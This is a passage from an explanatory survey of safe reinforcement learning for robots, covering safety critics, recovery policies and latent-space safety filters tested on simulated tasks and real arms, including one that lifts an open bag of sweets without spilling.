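This record depends on the change being mild. In simulated tests with four kinds of more awkward footwear, including skates, the original policy had a fall rate of 55.4%. Training reduced this to 6.3%, but a real robot would fall early in training, and the system cannot stand it back up. Tsuruhara and colleagues consider the system impractical for footwear that often makes the robot fall.

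### Why this suits small robots

APRL does not try to prevent every fall. Smith and colleagues did not consider this a major problem for their small robot, which wore a 3D-printed protective shell, but they expect it to be more serious for larger robots. A robot twice as big in every dimension weighs about eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with about sixteen times the energy. It is also harder to pick up and more dangerous to stand next to.

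APRL begins with small movements because a four-legged robot can stand still without effort. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues point out that this does not carry over to two-legged robots that must balance continuously. Staying close to a standing pose may make such a robot fall.

Researchers who train humanoids on hardware have protected the robot with outside equipment or worked on softening its falls. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm protects and guides a humanoid while it learns to walk at a precise speed. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) describes a policy that makes a robot fall softly and end up in a chosen pose.

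*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar test on a G1 humanoid. A researcher pushed the robot over as it walked on the spot, and it braced itself against the floor to protect its critical parts. It had learned this before the test, and the researchers switched it to the falling policy at the moment of the push. A robot that fell unexpectedly during training would have to detect the fall early enough to switch policies itself.

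## Learning what is dangerous from labelled failures

An engineer who can't calculate a robot's unsafe set can usually still tell when the robot has failed. In 2020, three groups of researchers built methods that need only this yes-or-no signal. Each method trains a safety critic that learns which earlier actions led to the failures. Because the critic needs failures to learn from, one that Smith and colleagues trained from scratch on a walking robot learned too late to prevent the early falls.

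### How a critic turns failures into warnings

Let c be 1 if the agent has failed and 0 otherwise. A program that only learned to predict c would recognise a failure once it had happened. The safety critic Q(s, a) instead estimates the risk of a later failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. Training moves each estimate towards the target

c + (1 − c) · γ · Q(next state, next action)

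If the agent has already failed, the target is 1, and the factor 1 − c removes any later risk because the episode ends at the failure. Otherwise, the target is the estimated risk one step later, multiplied by the discount factor γ.

Suppose a robot arm pushes a cup towards the edge of a table, and the third push knocks it off. Let γ be 0.7. The critic starts with estimates of zero, and the software goes through a recording of the accident four times:

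1. The cup on the floor gets a risk of 1.
2. The third push gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.
3. The second push gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
4. The first push gets 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.343.

The warning moves back one step each time. Once the critic is trained, a filter rejects every action whose risk is above a threshold ε. Both γ and ε affect how early it steps in:

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the first push | 0.125 | 0.343 | 0.729 |
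| Risk of the second push | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Risk of the third push | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Blocked if ε = 0.4 | Third | Second and third | All |
| Blocked if ε = 0.2 | Second and third | All | All |

If the arm can stop immediately, the filter only has to block the third push. If the arm needs an extra step to stop, the filter has to block the second push too. So the engineer still influences where the filter intervenes, but through two numbers that have no direct physical meaning.

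With γ = 1, the critic would estimate the probability of ever failing. All three pushes would then have a risk of 1, and the critic could not distinguish an immediate danger from a distant one. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) similarly found that when γ was too high, the high-risk area around each obstacle spread until safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart. They used γ values from 0.5 to 0.85 and thresholds from 0.05 to 0.35, depending on the task. If failure is certain, these settings trigger an intervention two to eight steps in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) make the time limit explicit by training a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will fall within a set number of steps.

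The estimates also depend on the policy. The numbers in the table assume that the arm always keeps pushing. If it makes each later push with probability one half and otherwise leaves the cup alone for good, the risk of the first push falls from 0.343 to 0.086. A critic trained on reckless behaviour will therefore overestimate the risk of a careful agent's actions and restrict it too much, as with Recovery RL on the A1, where the recovery policy acted in 75.6% of steps.

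### Practising where failure is cheap

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL ("safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning"), a method that trains the critic in one setting and uses it in another. During pre-training, the agent practises an easier task where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator. During fine-tuning, it learns the real task, using the critic to avoid unsafe actions.

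Pre-training data from a random policy would make even careful actions look dangerous, because reckless ones often followed them. SQRL therefore trains the critic mainly on recent runs in which the critic was filtering the agent's actions. During these runs, the software chooses actions just below the threshold more often, to collect the most data about the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

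During fine-tuning, the software samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose risk is above the threshold and picks one of the rest. If none is left, it takes the least risky action, which typically steadies the robot but earns little more reward in that episode. Training also penalises the policy for proposing risky actions, so it gradually needs less filtering.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks:

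| Task | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur robot | Walk at 0.3 m/s | Walk at 0.4 m/s | Falling over |
| Five-fingered hand | Turn a cube by 90° | Turn it by an extra 45° | Dropping the cube |
| Navigation | Reach a goal past two lava pits | Reach the goal without falling in | Entering the lava |

They compared SQRL with several earlier safe methods and with SAC, a standard learning algorithm that had the same pre-training but no safety critic. During fine-tuning, the SQRL agent fell into the lava in about 1% of episodes. Minitaur fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with SAC. It also learned faster and more steadily with SQRL, because SAC kept trying new policies that made it fall and lose reward. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but its critic was overcautious and SAC did the task better.

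These rates exclude failures during pre-training, which lasted 500,000 steps for Minitaur and a million for the hand. Those failures matter less if they happen in a simulator, but SQRL has not removed them.

The threshold ε let the researchers choose how much risk to accept. In the navigation task, the shortest route was a narrow bridge between the lava pits. The agent took the long way round with ε = 0.05 and crossed the bridge with ε = 0.2. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend tuning γ and ε during pre-training, since testing values on the real task would be unsafe.

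Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy during fine-tuning keeps its discounted risk of failure below the threshold, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The critic must be exact, a safe action must always exist, and the pre-training data must cover every state and action that comes up during fine-tuning. A new task is likely to break the last assumption, since the agent has to visit new states or take new actions. The researchers did not rely on these assumptions in their experiments.

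### Collecting failures on purpose

Recovery RL adds a recovery policy that is also learned. A task policy is trained only to earn reward. Whenever it proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy is trained only to lower the critic's risk estimate, so neither policy has to balance reward against safety.

Before the agent started the task, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded failures. The recordings don't need to show the task done well. For the navigation tasks, they started the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper lifts a red block from among others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random movements near it to make toppling likely.

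| Task | Recorded steps | Steps showing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze, from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 |
| Real surgical robot, from camera images | 6,000 | 649 |

On the block-lifting task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results. Without any training on recordings, performance was much worse. The critic and recovery policy also keep learning during the task, but switching this off hurt performance much less.

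Thananjeyan and colleagues train the task policy on the action it proposed, even when the recovery policy replaced that action, as Yang and colleagues later did. The task policy can then learn what happens when it proposes something dangerous. When Thananjeyan and colleagues trained it on the replacement action instead, the agent rarely completed the task.

They compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained agent and five safe methods, including SQRL and a simple penalty in the reward. Every method with a safety critic received the same recordings. The main measure was

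(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

On this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in the simulated tasks. However, a very cautious agent can score well on this ratio despite succeeding less often. For example, an agent with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, while one with 100 successes and 9 violations scores 10.1. Caution mostly doesn't explain Recovery RL's results, because it succeeded about as often as the best alternative, or more often, in every simulated task except lifting a block near a moving arm.

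In the two block-lifting tasks, a recovery policy that learned to predict the effects of its actions and planned up to 15 steps ahead did much better than one that learned directly which action lowers the estimated risk. Planning may have helped by making up for errors in the critic.

### Tests on a surgical robot

The physical experiments used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cable-driven arms are expensive, delicate and imprecise. From small camera images, the agent had to guide the tip of an arm to within 2 mm of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. The researchers ran Recovery RL three times, along with an unconstrained agent and one that learned under a constraint with an adjustable weight. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about triple that of the better of the other two agents. The unconstrained agent never made progress from the harder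 of two starting positions.

In another experiment, the arm had to stay out of an invisible zone in the middle of its workspace. Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations than the other two agents.

Even the yes-or-no signal here required training a separate neural network to detect collisions with the obstacles from the robot's readings and joint positions. If this network missed a collision, the critic would learn that a dangerous action was safe.

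Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was active during each violation. In the standard block-lifting task, it was active in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had flagged the danger but the recovery policy could not prevent the failure, perhaps because the warning came too late. On the surgical robot with the printed obstacles, it was not active in any violation, so the critic had failed to flag the danger and a better recovery policy would not have helped. The researchers suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the system could use the critic's warning to call a person instead.

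### Overestimating risk on purpose

A critic is most likely to be wrong about actions that rarely appear in its data, and an error in the optimistic direction can lead straight to a failure. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, make the critic err towards caution by adding a term to the error that training minimises:

α · ( average Q of recorded actions − average Q of actions the current policy would choose )

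Training can reduce this term by raising the estimated risk of the actions the policy would choose, relative to the recorded ones. The two averages cancel if the policy only repeats recorded actions. When it starts to choose a new action, that action's estimated risk rises above what the data alone would give, by an amount that the weight α controls.

The software then samples up to 100 actions, looking for one whose risk is below the threshold. The threshold becomes stricter after a bad round of training. If the agent has just failed more often than the engineer permits, the threshold drops below zero, so no action passes and the software takes the least risky one it found.

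Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings, including a robot arm that pushes an upright block without toplling it and a Laikago robot that learns to walk. Failure rates were up to 50% lower than with earlier methods, and the agents did the tasks about as well or better. Two of the earlier methods also eventually had almost no failures, but they took much longer than the conservative critic to reach that point. A stricter limit on failures slowed learning.

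Unlike the other two methods, this one can start without any recorded failures, but it must then fail a few times to learn what failure is. Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, the agents failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate. The failure rate fell below the permitted level after about 500 episodes. The researchers prove that if the limit tightens over time, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps. Learning to walk also required starting with a policy that could already keep Laikago standing.

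### Where the failures come from

Training the critic in advance can prevent most of these early failures. Ascari and colleagues tested this in simulated city navigation, where an agent with a pretrained critic had almost no violations. When the critic instead learned during the task, the agent had 87% and 83% fewer violations than the two other methods that reliably solved the task, but it still had to experience some itself.

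A simulator can supply as many failures as the critic needs. It can also label them more usefully, because it can restart a robot from thousands of half-fallen poses, which would be harder with a real one. *SAC-Loco* (2025) describes software that disturbs a simulated four-legged robot until it fails and saves the states from the last 150 steps before each failure. The software then restarts the robot from each saved state with a recovery policy in control and records whether it survives. From these results, the critic learns which states the recovery policy can still handle, and the filter can use this to decide whether to step in.

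Failures on the real machine are more realistic, but collecting them means causing them deliberately. It may be acceptable to steer a surgical robot into a plastic obstacle 649 times, but not to crash a car that often. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest reusing failures from other tasks the robot has already attempted. Logs of normal operation are less useful because they contain very few violations, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues noted.

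### When the new task is different

Whatever its source, the data comes from a particular machine, environment and way of behaving. SQRL's tests changed the task only modestly, with a third more speed, an extra eighth of a turn or 25% more friction under the robot's feet. Even so, when the critic stopped learning, it overestimated the danger of the new task, and Minitaur earned considerably less reward.

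A critic can also make the opposite and more dangerous error of giving a low risk estimate for a situation it has never seen. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses this with a critic that estimates both the risk and how uncertain that estimate is. A recovery policy takes over if either is too high. The researchers trained this policy on examples in which a person steered the robot back to safety when it was close to failing.

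They tested this on two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm that learned to plug in a USB connector. The method reduced unsafe events by 13.4% to 57.1% compared with methods that use a recovery policy but react only to risk. The drawback is that the robot must also avoid harmless but unfamiliar situations, much like an agent under a robust shield.

### Learning what is still avoidable

All three methods from 2020 estimate what will happen under the agent's own policy. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a critic to estimate what will happen if the agent takes the best possible action at every later step. In the cup example, this critic would allow the first two pushes if the arm could still stop afterwards. The aim is to learn the boundary of the unsafe set, which does not depend on the policy.

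Sue and colleagues find this boundary by rewarding the agent at every step for keeping away from failure and penalising it when it fails. A fixed penalty would work poorly because discounting shrinks it when failure is many steps away. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 that is 20 steps away counts as only 1.2, while the agent can collect up to 8.8 in discounted rewards before then. A state from which failure is certain could therefore still have a positive value.

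The penalty for failure grows with time at the same rate as discounting shrinks it, so it always counts as at least 10, which is more than the reward the agent can collect beforehand. In theory, all states from which the agent can avoid failure have positive values and all others have negative ones, so a threshold of zero separates the two. But the method needs more information than a yes-or-no signal, because the reward at each step depends on the distance to the failure set.

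In practice, the learned values were not accurate enough for a threshold of zero. In a simulation where a car had to reach a goal on the far side of a forbidden circle, Sue and colleagues searched for the best threshold and settled on 67.38:

| Method | Average return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Constraint whose weight fades over time | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Q-learning filter | 7.1 | 100% |
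| Constraint with an adjustable weight | 2.8 | 100% |
| Penalty in the reward | −2.1 | 100% |

The filter had the highest return of the three methods that were always safe, although results varied a lot between runs. Raising the threshold made the car safer and lowered its return. The filter also worked with policies it had not trained alongside. It kept a random policy and two learned policies safe in every episode, and a third learned policy safe in 98.8% of episodes.

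The researchers then tested the filter on a real silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats the metal coils inside it. The limb had to stay within 30° of vertical while it followed a fixed sequence of movements. No usable equations describe how it moves, so they trained the filter in a simulator built from recorded movements. The simulator's predictions were off by about 15°, but the limb stayed within its limit when they raised the threshold to 90. Raising the threshold can therefore make up for an inaccurate simulator, although it made the filter very restrictive.

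The filter is no longer guaranteed to be safe once its learned values are inexact. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) restore a guarantee by giving the learned filter the form of a small optimisation problem, which lets them certify that it stays safe. They have tested it only in numerical examples.

### Spending a safety budget

Some harm is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no estimate may not be enough. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic that predicts how much more cost the agent will incur in an episode and compares it with the remainder of a fixed budget. After training, the agent's networks stay fixed, and it adapts to a new task by taking the history of its earlier attempts as input, which is called in-context learning. The critic also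 uses this history, in a compressed internal representation called a latent space.

The filter scores several candidate actions, using the highest of four critics' cost predictions for each as a precaution. An action whose predicted cost fits the remaining budget keeps its full weight, and one that would exceed the budget by x has its weight multiplied by e⁻ˣ. With 5 units left, an action with a predicted cost of 4 keeps its full weight, while one with a predicted cost of 7 keeps about 14%. The filter therefore makes exceeding the budget less likely but does not rule it out.

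Kwon and colleagues compared the same kind of agent with and without this filter on five simulated tasks. In SafetyPoint, the agent has to find a goal while avoiding obstacles that it can't sense from a distance and that are in different places than during training. The filtered agent had a higher cost than the unfiltered one in its first attempts, but from about the third attempt onwards its average cost was 25.3% lower (2.99 instead of 4.0). Across all attempts and a range of budgets, the filter mainly improved the return, which was 36.3% higher on average, while the cost was only 2.1% lower.

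On SafetyHalfCheetah, where a two-legged runner has to match an unfamiliar target speed, the filter cut the cost by 81% but also cut the return by 39%. The software predicted the next latent state least accurately on this task, which may have made the filter too cautious. On a similar task with the four-legged Ant, where those predictions were much more accurate, the cost fell by 74% and the return rose by 31%.

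The filtered agents stayed within most of the budgets the researchers set. They exceeded a budget mainly when it was close to zero, because even a small error in the critic's prediction was enough to push them over.

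## A robot arm that must not spill an open bag of sweets

A robot arm has to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. If it pulls the closed end up too sharply, the sweets slide out. A person can recognise a spill at a glance, but an engineer would struggle to write a formula for one, because the sweets are hidden inside a soft bag that changes shape in the gripper. There is also no good simulator of the bag. Even the filter of Sue and colleagues, which learned which failures were still avoidable, required the distance to failure at every step.

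*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the missing formulas with networks trained on camera images. People record the robot handling the bag and mark the images that show spilled sweets. Software then works out which situations make a spill unavoidable. The resulting latent safety filter has no formal guarantee, unlike a shield computed from an exact model.

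### A backwards calculation on camera images

The filter is based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the formal name for the backwards calculation that finds the unsafe set as the states where V is negative. The calculation also yields a safety policy, which always picks the action that leads to the highest V. In the classical version, an engineer supplies the state variables, the equations of motion and a function that measures the distance to failure. The latent safety filter learns a substitute for each:

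1. A world model replaces the state variables and the equations. One network, the encoder, compresses the camera images into a latent state z, which is a long list of numbers. Another predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
2. A failure classifier replaces the distance function. It gives each latent state a margin l(z), which is positive if the image looks safe and negative if it shows a failure.
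3. A third network estimates V, and a fourth serves as the safety policy.

Training reduces the classifier's total error, which adds up max(0, δ − l(z)) for every image people marked as safe and max(0, δ + l(z)) for every image they marked as a failure. If δ is 0.5, a safe image with a margin of 0.2 adds an error of 0.3, and one with a margin of 0.6 adds none. Without δ, the classifier could reach zero error by giving every image a margin of zero.

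The value then follows from the same equation as for the cart, with latent states in place of positions and speeds:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

For the bag, z contains almost 100,000 numbers, so V cannot be computed on a grid. The software instead approximates V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. It encodes a recorded image, tries out actions and uses the world model to predict what follows. These imagined runs have to be short because the predictions become less accurate over time, but the real robot does not have to spill any more sweets.

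### Finding the danger before the spill

A simplified version of the task has five situations:

| Situation | l | What the robot can do | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bag flat on the table | 1 | Wait, or raise the closed end | 1 |
| 2. Closed end raised, sweets at rest | 1 | Lower the bag, or pull harder | 1 |
| 3. Sweets sliding inside the bag | 1 | Nothing that stops them | −1 |
| 4. Sweets at the opening | 1 | Nothing that stops them | −1 |
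| 5. Sweets on the table | −1 | Nothing that undoes the spill | −1 |

The classifier reacts only to situation 5, since no earlier image shows a spill. The calculation starts with V equal to l and updates the values in rounds:

1. Every action in situation 4 leads to situation 5, so V(4) = min(1, −1) = −1.
2. Every action in situation 3 leads to situation 4, so V(3) also becomes −1.
3. In situation 2, the robot can return to situation 1 or go on to situation 3, so V(2) = min(1, max(1, −1)) = 1. After this, nothing changes.

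The unsafe set therefore contains situations 3, 4 and 5, although people marked only situation 5. A filter that uses V lets the robot raise the closed end but blocks the harder pull.

Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated task where a gripper knocked over two blocks in a sequence of 28 steps. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks lay flat. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip.

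In practice, training needs a discount factor γ to converge, and the equation becomes

V(z) = (1 − γ) · l(z) + γ · min{ l(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

Discounting blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe states. With margins of 1 before the failure and −1 after it, a state k steps before a certain failure has the value 1 − 2γᵏ. If γ is 0.9, this value is positive until the failure is six steps away, so a filter with a threshold of zero would react too late. If γ is 0.995, the filter would react up to 138 steps ahead. Engineers also raise the threshold, ε, slightly above zero to allow for errors in the networks. It was 0.4 in the main simulated test and 0.3 on the real arm. At each step, the world model predicts the result of the proposed action, and the safety policy takes over if the predicted value V is ε or less.

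### Checking the filter against an exact answer

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and has to steer around a round obstacle. The problem has only three state variables, so a computer can find the true unsafe set on a grid. The latent filter, which received images and the car's heading, classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a filter trained on the car's exact position. The researchers also started the car in 250 states from which a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle. The latent filter's safety policy avoided it from 240 of them, and the other filter's policy from 246.

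They then trained a world model on recordings without any right turns. The resulting filter classified a state as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car, so it restricted the car more than necessary. Leaving a type of failure out of the recordings would be more dangerous, because a filter can only prevent outcomes that its world model can predict.

### A comparison with SQRL

In the next test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. The arm's policy had learned the task with a penalty for toppling blocks, but it still toppled a block in more than a third of the runs.

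Nakamura and colleagues added either the latent filter or the safety critic from SQRL to this policy. Both methods used the same world model and failure classifier, and both assumed that the robot would act as safely as possible after the proposed action. Unlike the latent filter, SQRL's critic estimates a discounted risk, so its threshold determines how early it intervenes.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Unfinished |
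|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers 50 runs. Tightening SQRL's threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 prevented three more accidents but left 33 more runs unfinished. The latent filter was about as safe as the stricter SQRL filter and never stopped the arm from finishing. It beat the unfiltered policy by eight runs, though some of that gap could be chance. The researchers report only one threshold for the latent filter, so the test doesn't show whether it is as sensitive to its threshold as SQRL is.

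### The real bag

Nakamura and colleagues tested a single filter with several kinds of controller on a real robot, a Franka Research 3 arm with one camera on its wrist and another beside the table. When a person steered the arm by remote control, the filter stopped them from yanking the bag up by its closed end. It slowed the arm but let it move when they swung the bag from side to side, and it did not intervene when they lifted the bag by its open end.

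The researchers then trained two policies on 100 demonstrations each. The good policy learned from an expert who gripped the bag in the middle. The weak one learned from an expert who lifted it by the closed end, which was harmless during the demonstrations because the researchers had sealed the bag from the inside. With an open bag, the weak policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. The spills were also smaller with the filter. The unfiltered policy often spilled about 85% of the bag's contents, while three of the four filtered spills involved a single sweet and the fourth involved 24% of the contents.

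The good policy dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. However, the comparison measured spills, not how often the weak policy still lifted the bag.

The same filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth, none of which appeared in its training data. It failed with two of the three kinds of M&M's that the researchers tried, which come in stiffer, more papery bags. This is probably because the vision network recognised the bags as similar objects but the world model had never learned how they move.

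### What people still had to do

Nobody wrote an equation for the bag or designed a rescue movement, but the filter still depended on a lot of preparation:

| What a filter needs | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The failure set | People marked the images that showed spilled sweets |
| A model of the dynamics | 1,300 recorded trajectories |
| The boundary at which to intervene | Software calculated V, and people set ε |
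| A fallback controller | Software trained the safety policy inside the world model |

Of the 1,300 trajectories, 1,000 came from random movements, which need little human help. People demonstrated the other 300, half of them careful grasps and half deliberate spills. Spilling sweets 150 times is tedious but harmless, whereas a similar filter for boiling oil would need recordings of dangerous spills. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could do the marking instead. A new kind of failure would require a new classifier and value function.

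### Small corrections instead of a full takeover

The latent filter switches between the task policy and the safety policy. The safety policy maximises V regardless of the task, so it may hold the bag down. When the task policy gets control back, it proposes the same lift again, and the robot gets stuck. Hsu and colleagues show that an agent can reach the best safe reward under a filter of this kind, but their result doesn't apply here because it requires the agent to learn to work with the filter, and this task policy is fixed.

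Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, present LatentCBF, which corrects an action only as much as safety requires. It is a control barrier function, like the technique that Liu and colleagues compared with ATACOM. Let Q(z, a) be the value V after action a, and let Q\* be the highest value that any action offers. The filter accepts an action only if

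Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α · (Q\* − ε)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The robot may therefore use up only part of its remaining safety margin in a single step. Suppose ε is 0.05, α is 0.85 and the safest action has a value of 0.45. An action then needs a value of at least 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.39. If the policy proposes a steep diagonal lift with a value of 0.10, a switching filter with the same ε would allow it and take over completely a moment later. LatentCBF rejects it immediately and looks for the most similar action that passes, such as the same sideways movement with less lift. It can check 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds.

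This only works if Q distinguishes slightly risky actions from very safe ones, and the original training method did not produce a Q that did. In the five-situation example, V jumps from 1 to −1 with nothing in between because the classifier's margin also jumps. Nakamura and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how smoothly the system moves, the maximum steepness of V is at most proportional to that of l. They therefore changed the classifier's training to make the margin rise gradually between failed and safe latent states. This required no extra human labels, such as how close the robot was to a spill. In a simulated driving task, the largest jump in the margin from one step to the next fell from 1.2 to 0.17, and the classifier stayed as accurate as before.

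The second problem was that the original value function learned only from the safety policy's actions. A policy that avoids spills by never lifting the bag provides no data about lifting, so the estimates were poor for the actions a task policy proposes. LatentCBF trains on an equal mixture of imagined runs by both policies.

The researchers tested both changes on the real bag with a task policy that had learned from safe and unsafe demonstrations. They ran each version 20 times from each of three starting positions:

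| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the gradual margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but did not increase the number of successful lifts. The third row shows that LatentCBF needs the gradual margin to outperform the switching filter. The mixed training data also mattered in a separate test with a fixed unsafe lift. LatentCBF slid the bag along the table instead of raising it, while a version trained without the mixture moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

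All the remaining stalls came from one starting position, where the policy sometimes chose a safe grip and sometimes an unsafe one. LatentCBF stalled in 60% of those runs. Its corrections occasionally moved the arm into positions that the policy's demonstrations had not covered, and the policy could not continue from there. LatentCBF is also less general than the original filter, because it must be trained with the task policy it will later correct.

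### Dangers that a camera does not show

All these filters assume that the images contain the information needed to judge safety. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when the images do not. In their first task, a robot arm holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and must lift the pan before the wax exceeds 72°C. The task policy never lifts the pan, so only the filter can prevent overheating.

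The researchers trained one filter on images from an ordinary camera and another on ordinary and infrared images together. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in time in all 20 of its trials. The filter without infrared failed to lift it in 17 of 20. It usually intervened before the wax overheated, but its safety policy then left the pan on the hotplate. Because its world model could not track the temperature, the policy had not learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating.

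Engineers can look for this problem before they build a filter. Kim and colleagues estimate how much an image X reveals about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before looking at the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty remaining afterwards. The ordinary images removed about 22% of the uncertainty, and the infrared images about 80%. The gap looked much smaller when measured by accuracy, with a simple classifier getting 87% of the labels right from ordinary images and 97% from infrared ones. This is because most images were safe, so always predicting "safe" would have scored well.

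The robot may not need an infrared camera after training. The researchers trained another world model that received only ordinary images but also had to predict the infrared ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Because it still could not measure the temperature, it intervened more cautiously, at about 67°C on average compared with 71°C for the filter with infrared, and its timing varied more.

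In their second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. The camera shows the rice only once it lands on the plate, which is too late to prevent the spill. A touch sensor in the gripper helps, because a full bottle feels different from an empty one. For more than half of 50 spills, the world model with only a camera had put the probability of a spill below 20% beforehand. With the touch sensor, it did so for one.

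To make up for the poor predictions, Kim and colleagues used the recorded spills to choose the predicted probability of a spill at which the filter steps in, aiming to let about 12% of spills through. This threshold was 2% for the camera-only filter and 24% for the filter with touch. Both filters then let the robot spill rice in 14% of runs with a full bottle, so the missing sensor did not make the robot less safe, but it did make the filter block more harmless pours. With an empty bottle, the camera-only filter allowed 18% of pours, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

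### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

Hidden properties such as friction can also make the same movement succeed one time and fail the next. The original latent filter averages over the outcomes its world model predicts. If an action has an 80% chance of leading to a state with a value of 0.8 and a 20% chance of leading to one with a value of −0.9, the average is 0.46. The filter therefore allows the action, even though one time in five it makes failure certain.

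Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, judge each action by its worst plausible outcome instead. Classical reachability does this too, but it relies on an engineer to set limits on physical disturbances, such as how strong the wind can be, and a latent state has no such physical quantities. Their method, LUCID, trains an extra network to change the world model's predictions for the worse. The changed predictions must stay close to the original ones and resemble states from real recordings. The researchers set both limits using recordings kept out of training.

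In one simulated task, an arm tilts a block to slide a second block onto a third, and the sliding block's weight and friction vary at random. One task policy failed in 54% of runs without a filter, 54% with the ordinary latent filter and 19% with LUCID. Its success rate rose from 44% without a filter to 73% with LUCID. A second policy's failure rate fell less, from 42% to 24%. When the researchers dropped the requirement that predictions resemble real recordings, the filter guarded against accidents that could not happen, and neither policy ever completed the task. On a real arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, LUCID cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

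### Stating the constraint with a picture

A filter trained to prevent spilled sweets can't guard against a different danger. If a user wants a cleaning robot to keep one corner of a table clear today and another tomorrow, engineers would have to train two filters. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) train a single filter that also takes the constraint as an input. The user specifies the constraint with a picture of the unwanted result, such as objects lying in the wrong corner.

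AnySafe replaces the failure classifier with a measure of similarity between the current scene and the user's picture. The scene counts as a failure when the two are too similar. During training, the software picks random images from the recordings and treats each as something to avoid, so the value function learns to handle many constraints.

General-purpose image features were a poor measure of similarity, so Agrawal and colleagues trained a small network to make similarity depend on where the objects are. In a simulated driving test, adding this network reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter classified as safe from 48% to 8%. The filter was then about as accurate as one trained for a single constraint.

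A person steered a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table with a brush. The researchers recorded 30 sweeps towards different forbidden regions and replayed them with the filter on. The objects came too close to the forbidden region less than 2% of the time. For comparison, the researchers trained three ordinary latent filters for three fixed regions. When a picture showed a place between two of those regions, AnySafe detected the danger, but none of the three ordinary filters did.

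This flexibility needed more labels. The researchers recorded 1,300 trajectories and labelled the positions of the objects in 300 of them. They labelled another 4,000 images to set the limit at which images count as too similar. A user can adjust this limit to make the filter more cautious, without retraining it. However, the pictures have to resemble those in the training data, and the labels describe only positions. A user can therefore choose which part of the table to protect, but can't use a picture of a broken cup to forbid breakages.

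### Stating the constraint in a sentence

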